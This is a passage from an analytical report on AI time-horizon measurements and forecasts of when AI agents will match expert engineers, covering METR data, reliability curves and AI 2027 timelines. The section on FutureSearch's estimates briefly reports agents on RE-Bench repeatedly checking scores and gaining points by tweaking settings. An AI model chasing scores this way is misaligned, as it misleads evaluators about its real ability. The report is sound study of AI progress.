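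A four-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, and their success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, allowing three attempts per task raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%. The rate would rise to 88% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

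An agent with a 12-hour horizon also may not match experts on 12-hour tasks. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, so the horizon doesn't show how often people succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those failures would raise horizons by 28–47%. On the other hand, METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average and don't know the code beforehand. A kernel specialist would finish a kernel task sooner, so measuring in specialists' hours would shorten the agent's horizon.

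### The trend up to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Progress since then has been faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from a new mix of tasks. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

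By then there were few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

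A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold growth for a seven-month doubling time. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated tenfold growth. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget, but METR's November figures don't show one yet.

The choice between the two doubling times matters even over a single year. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In a year, that would grow to 16 hours at the slower rate and to 50 at the faster one, which is longer than a working week of about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she chose a figure in between, 24 hours, as her median forecast for the end of the year.

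The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a plausible systematic error could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are and might affect the doubling time.

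It is also unclear whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. All four fit about equally well. One of them levels off and almost never reaches a horizon of a month. These are the average predicted dates for the other three:

| Growth curve | One-month horizon at 50% success | One-month horizon at 80% success | 125-year horizon at 50% success |
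|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with a constant doubling time | September 2028 | October 2030 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with a shrinking doubling time | November 2027 | January 2029 | December 2029 |

The newer results suggest an earlier date for the first milestone. A working month is about 167 hours, or two doublings from a working week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model would reach a one-month horizon in the first half of 2027.

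### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also includes tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on those than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of them useful. On another task, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

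The models could have come close and still scored zero, since one serious flaw may make an evaluation as useless as a hopeless one. The task is still relevant to unusual hardware, because designing an evaluation resembles building the verifier that each new chip needs. A kernel verifier should be easier to build, because there is usually a reference program to compare the kernel against.

METR had seen a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks.

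### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI systems speed up AI research, the horizon could double even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for this effect at one company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

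METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

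That range is too wide for a precise forecast. Progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace would take about 16 months at 1.1 times that pace, 13 at 1.4 times, nine at twice and six at 2.9 times.

Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers one reader's alternative, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A single jump brings all later milestones forward by the same amount, whereas the effect of a faster rate grows with a milestone's distance.

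METR's 3.6-month doubling time is based partly on models that Anthropic and its competitors built with AI's help, so it already includes some of the speedup from that help. A forecaster who halved it to 1.8 months because research now goes twice as fast would count some of that speedup twice.

### From 50% success to 99%

A company that relies on a payment program or a production kernel needs it to work far more than half the time. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

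The logistic curve can be extended to 99%. It is easiest to do this with odds, which are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. The curve through both of Opus 4.6's points is

odds of success = (720 / t)^0.595

This gives odds of 4 for a 70-minute task. For odds of 99, the task has to last about 19 seconds, or about 2,260 times less than 720 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a different curve. A long task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. Ord therefore assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. The success rate then falls by half over each further stretch of the same length, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

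success rate = 2^(−t/720)

For Opus 4.6, this gives a success rate of 50% on 12-hour tasks, 25% on 24-hour tasks and 12.5% on 36-hour tasks. The 99% horizon is 720 × log₂(1/0.99) minutes, or about 10 minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

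The choice of formula alone makes the 99% horizon about 33 times as long on one curve as on the other. That difference equals five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the recent rate.

The constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, far longer than METR's estimate of 70 minutes. Ord abandoned that model in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis of METR's data in which agents were most likely to fail early in a task. That makes 99% horizons shorter than Ord's first model predicts. The new curve fits the data about as well as METR's logistic curve but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

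So neither 19 seconds nor 10 minutes is a measurement. METR (2026) explains that the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, even if it does no worse on short ones.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a perfect score on far fewer tasks would prove little. METR's January suite had 228 tasks of all lengths combined. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

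Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. The reanalysis with four growth curves accounts for some one-hour tasks being much harder than others. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about five minutes on tasks picked at random, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes. In the comments, METR's staff reply that their method already reflects most of the variation between tasks. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that the five-minute figure is so low because the reanalysis treats errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

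Time horizons are also a poor measure of how well agents handle edge cases, because they are based on the share of tasks an agent completes, not the share of inputs its code handles correctly. A programmer can write a binary search in a few minutes, well within current horizons, but Bloch's version contained a bug that ordinary tests missed. An agent could complete 99% of tasks that take a programmer a week and still leave such bugs in its code.

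A 99% success rate isn't necessarily the expert standard either. The reanalysis that Ord accepted finds that people do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, but worse on very short ones. A forecast about rare failures therefore needs to start from repeated measurements of how often agents' code fails on rare inputs, along with the same figure for engineers' code, rather than from the 50% trend.

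### How long hard tasks might lag

For longer and less familiar tasks, forecasters sometimes assume that hard work follows the same trend with a delay. Suppose the horizon on hard tasks is always 1/k of the horizon on ordinary tasks, and both double every D months. The hard-task horizon then needs log₂(k) doublings to reach today's ordinary horizon, so

delay = D × log₂(k)

If hard tasks trail by a factor of 33, they are about five doublings behind. That is a delay of 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 35 months if it is seven months. An error in the factor has little effect on the delay, because making the factor twice as large adds only one doubling.

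METR found some evidence for this pattern when it compared several kinds of work, which showed similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons on visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, mainly because the models were poor at reading the screen. By the formula, visual computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind software tasks at the current doubling time.

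The formula fails if hard tasks improve more slowly. Suppose ordinary horizons double every 3.6 months and hard-task horizons every seven, starting from the same 33-fold gap. The table shows how much later hard tasks reach each level:

| When ordinary tasks reach the level | Delay if hard tasks double every 3.6 months | Delay if hard tasks double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 18 months | 35 months |
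| In one year | 18 months | 47 months |
| In two years | 18 months | 58 months |

With unequal rates, each year of progress on ordinary tasks adds about 11 months to the delay. By the time hard tasks reach the level ordinary tasks are at today, the gap has grown from 33-fold to about 900-fold. A forecaster who measured k once and assumed it was constant would be wrong by years.

A single measurement of the gap isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' decisions covered several models, but it was too imprecise to show whether the gap was growing. How the gap changes probably depends on the kind of hard code. It may shrink for code on unusual chips that have a compiler and a verifier, and grow for problems with no way to score partial progress.

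### Benchmark horizons and real work

Some commentators think the gap is already large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates each model's benchmark horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the horizons measured from staff use at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

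These ratios use the same models on both sides. They rise to 133 and 177 if the comparison is instead with the best model available on September 1, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That puts the internal horizons at only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If this is right, k isn't constant, so the delay formula doesn't apply to work inside AI companies.

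In March, Greenblatt estimated a two- or threefold gap, far smaller than Naam's 33-fold gap. At the current doubling time, that would mean a delay of four to six months, compared with 18 months for Naam's. But Naam's ratio applies at 80% success, and the gap seems to be smaller at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably a little under three hours, or about a fifteenth of a working week.

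Naam lists three replies to his argument, including that the Epoch index may not be the best measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. His comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI has about its internal use.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible, which could explain a large gap between an agent's time horizons at work and on the benchmark. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Opus 4.6's 94% horizon, read from its logistic curve, is about seven minutes, a tenth of its 80% horizon. The gap would therefore be tenfold even if the agent did possible tasks equally well in both settings. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, there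 would be no 80% horizon.

So the 33-fold figure is a poor value for k, but the gap is probably real. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. However, these tasks came from a research organization, and kernel engineers can check much more of their work automatically.

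### Whether capability has a scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress, because capability has no unit that stands for the same amount at every level, as a degree of temperature does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

Time-horizon data can't show whether each added hour or each doubling represents an equal gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If hours count equally, that step was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. If doublings count equally, it was about a tenth of the gain from GPT-2, whose horizon was a second or two, to Opus 4.5 (about 1.3 doublings compared with 13 or 14).

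The Epoch index has the same weakness. It rises in nearly a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, and Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same progress on different scales. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability, a small improvement produces a large rise in the score, and progress can seem to speed up when it hasn't.

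This matters most for claims about rates. METR, for example, used an index of this kind to estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If a point at the top of the scale represents less improvement than a point lower down, some of the measured acceleration comes from the scale.

Nguyen and Fithian found a direct example in METR's data. They used the record of which AI systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

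The same number of doublings may therefore take very different amounts of progress, which is another reason to be careful with the delay formula. If OpenAI's internal tasks follow the same pattern, the 12-minute horizon is on the flat stretch, and a modest improvement in OpenAI's agents could lengthen it a lot.

Lewis's objection is much weaker against a forecast about a fixed set of tasks. Testing whether an agent equals the median of ten kernel engineers on 30 unpublished kernels requires only counting and timing, not a scale of general capability. But to predict from earlier results when an agent will reach that level, a forecaster still has to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should, because difficulty could level off again or rise unusually steeply for longer tasks.

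## Published forecasts and their record so far

None of the best-known forecasts gives a date for when AI will match expert engineers on edge cases, unusual hardware, performance-critical code or novel problems. The closest ones cover all the coding that AI companies do, which includes writing kernels and adapting software to new chips. These forecasts have changed a lot. A year ago, one prominent forecaster's median date for automating this work was 2032, and it is now 2027 or earlier.

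### What the milestones require

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its coding milestone is the Superhuman Coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines as an AI system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as an AI company's best engineer. The definition also requires that the company could run 30 agents for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 agents, and a task that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent about one hour.

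The definition is strict about rare work, because agents must be able to do tasks in every researcher's specialty. It is less strict about novel work, because it covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. The speed requirement is an average, so agents could be slow at the rarest tasks if they were fast enough at the others.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human engineers. Formally, the AI must work alone on 5% of the company's computing budget and get as much coding done as the human engineers would without AI, but it does not have to be 30 times as fast.

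An Automated Coder needs some competence at every kind of code essential to the company. If the agents couldn't write kernels for the company's next chip, research would eventually stall. But they wouldn't have to match the best kernel engineer, because a company might accept kernels that run at 80% of the expert's speed if the agents did everything else much faster. The milestone could therefore arrive before agents match experts on performance-critical code. It could also arrive afterward, if agents match kernel experts early because kernels are easy to check, but take longer to become good enough at other work.

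### How AI 2027 reached a date

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One extends the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. The other, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026, which is about what the best human would score in eight hours. They then estimated how long AI would take to get from that score to doing real work at an AI company.

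FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates of these gaps. The table gives median estimates in months, assuming that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace:

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or a detailed description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
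| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though these sums are only rough estimates of the median totals. A simulation then shortened these times to account for AI speeding up AI research.

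FutureSearch expected long tasks to be the easiest of the three for AI, but it allowed three times as long as Lifland did for work without tests. Its forecasters noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did, and earned many of their points by tweaking settings. Lifland thought an agent able to finish huge projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He also admitted that AI's progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its real-world impact had been smaller than he expected.

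The gap for specialized work is short because companies can usually fine-tune a model for a new use quickly. That assumption is reasonable for an AI company with plenty of its own code, but weaker for an obscure chip with little code to train on.

After adjusting for factors outside the models, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, Lifland gave 2030 and FutureSearch gave 2033. FutureSearch's 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The year in the scenario's title was the one its authors considered single most likely, and their medians were somewhat later.

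The simulation also contained a bug. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and will speed it up by a factor of 8.5 when the Superhuman Coder arrives, the model should have used a factor of 1.87 halfway there, but the code used 3.06. This made the model's median forecast about nine months earlier.

### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model starts with a guess about which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It uses METR's trend to calculate how much effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) that horizon requires. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, with limits on chips, money and staff slowing the growth and AI's help with research speeding it up.

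With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a Superhuman Coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old time-horizon model. About two of those years came from assuming less help from AI along the way, partly because the old model left out how much harder each further improvement gets. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and updating the settings each added a year.

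The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. A simplified calculation shows how much. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 10.7 doublings. If the first takes four months, the dates are:

| Each further doubling takes | One-year horizon at 80% success |
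|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | May 2028 |
| The same time | September 2029 |
| 10% more time | January 2032 |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, criticizes the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to the parameter that controls how doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

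### Extrapolating uplift minus one

By August the AI Futures Project had largely accepted this criticism. It gave the most weight to a new method that extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means engineers work no faster with AI than without it, so the project subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

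| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Both alternative values for today's uplift come from real data. METR's developer study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, and an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the 4 is a different kind of average.

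For hard code, the main difficulty is that uplift covers all of an engineer's coding. The full model includes a setting for how long difficult tasks remain after AI can do most of the work. In the uplift version, the forecasters estimate how fast uplift is growing now and use the model to infer when AI will be able to do the last tasks, without measuring the difficult ones. If AI improves more slowly on edge cases or novel problems than on ordinary code, the uplift trend may not show it until most of the ordinary code is automated.

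The model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. It represents the automated share of tasks with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, a number METR's note calls somewhat arbitrary. If the curve were scaled down to level off at 100%, about 5% of tasks would remain at the point where the original curve reaches full automation.

### How the medians moved

The table shows the forecasters' median dates after their own adjustments to the models. The first row is for the Superhuman Coder and the next three are for the Automated Coder.

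| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – | The new model expected less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Time horizons were growing faster |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Uplift and revenue methods supported slightly earlier dates |
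| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | METR found faster progress at Anthropic |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because METR had published a new version of its task suite and newer models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

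In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. But each forecaster had chosen the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced those choices without their noticing. They were still very uncertain, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He put his median later than the model's, partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress where artificial data is hard to rely on. The argument that AI will be late to match experts on rare code also depends on this shortage.

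Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the biggest change less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It includes everything an Automated Coder can do, so they must also expect an Automated Coder by then.

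The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The forecasters calculated that AI accounted for a speedup of about 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Several simple extrapolations in the November update give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the simulations that matched the speedup of 1.7, the full model's median was February 2027. These results are not fully independent, because most of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about its own staff. The team published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, so it is weak evidence that progress on edge cases or open-ended design has accelerated as much.

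Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar view by estimating how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if AI has doubled the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speedup at about 12 times.

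If coding uplift were also ten, the Automated Coder would be only about one more doubling, or five months, away under the August formula. But self-reports can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers showed.

### A simpler model and the companies' targets

METR's note offers its own forecast, with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The model assumes that people do only the work AI can't do, so if AI does a share f of the work,

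speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Research labor goes twice as fast at 50% automation, 20 times as fast at 95%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. The remaining 1% could consist largely of rare and novel problems, so even a forecast of 99% automation could come true before AI matches experts on them.

In METR's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about half as many doublings of effective compute as going from 50% to 99%. The last tasks could still take little calendar time to automate, because research would be moving much faster by then.

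The note's model took only about 15 hours to make and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. The note predates METR's evidence from Anthropic, and it assumes that uplift was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026, far below Cotra's estimate for November. Even so, it concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

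OpenAI said in its September report on research acceleration that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI attached no probability to this target, which doesn't specify how well the system must write any particular kind of code.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company's description includes being able to "write difficult codebases from scratch". This addresses difficult code more directly than most forecasts do, but it doesn't specify how difficult the codebases are or how good the result has to be.

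### Surveys, panels and markets

Large surveys usually ask about all human work. A 2023 survey asked AI academics when machines would be able to do every task better than people, without help, and the median answer was 2047. When the question was about being able to automate every job completely, the median answer was 2116. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that the wording had a large effect. The AI Futures Project cites both this survey and a combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

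Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes an AI Digest survey of 421 people. Half expected "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2030. That definition seems to include robotics, so a respondent could give a late date while expecting AI to match programmers years earlier.

The survey also asked directly about coding, but only about scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI describes as "resolving real-world GitHub issues in Python", and RE-Bench. The RE-Bench question is the closest to performance-critical code, because one of the benchmark's seven tasks is to optimize a GPU kernel. But the question asked for an average over the whole benchmark, so the survey didn't ask for a separate forecast of how well AI would do on the kernel.

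The LEAP panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters made errors in both directions, though most of the recent ones were too slow:

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
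| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey, RE-Bench by end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey, cybersecurity contest tasks by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most LEAP forecasters, 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. His own LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the panel's average but less than half the score that AI had reached a year early. He thinks this was partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers between the old trend and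 the new one.

Cotra made the same compromise in January, when she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In February Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though only four reliably. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

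That correction may have been too large. In November the best models could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, which is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. However, her guess was for tasks like METR's older ones, and the newer ones are more open-ended.

Cotra also questioned whether very long horizons mean much. Most software projects that take many months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, so an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. A possible exception, she suggested, is a mathematician's year-long struggle with one hard conjecture. Developing a novel algorithm may be similar, because nobody can divide the work into parts before finding the central idea.

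Company leaders' forecasts have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed. By September, the site had settled five forecasts, and four had failed because they were too optimistic. It deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its forecasts aren't a fair sample. Todd thinks AI leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

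Progress has been a little slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### Errors on work that is hard to check

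Most of these forecasts concern tasks that a program can score, so their record is mainly evidence about that kind of work. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench's tasks are clean compared with real AI research, which involves several projects at once and millions of lines of code. The forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead hasn't shown whose long-range forecast to trust.

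Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as test scores. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Revenue is some evidence of practical value, but customers could spend that much on routine code, so it doesn't show whether AI can handle rare, novel or performance-critical code.

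Two forecasts of how much AI would speed up software research have missed in opposite directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the speedup was smaller than *AI 2027* had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. By November, the speedup was larger than their newer model had predicted.

The forecasting error most relevant to novel problems comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Forecasters expected AI to take far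 longer than it did on at least some novel work, although a proof is work that others can check.

There is no comparable record for edge cases. For coding, the AI Digest asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and they could have predicted every score correctly without knowing how often an agent's code fails on a rare input.

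## What evidence would show that experts had been matched

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes how people who disagree about AI can each find support for their view in the same result. Those who expect slow progress can argue that the tasks AI has mastered were unusually easy to define and check, while those who expect fast progress can blame any remaining weakness on poor tools, which they expect engineers to improve soon. A test can settle whether AI matches expert engineers only if both sides accept the tasks, the experts and the pass mark before they see the result.

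### A test for each kind of hard code

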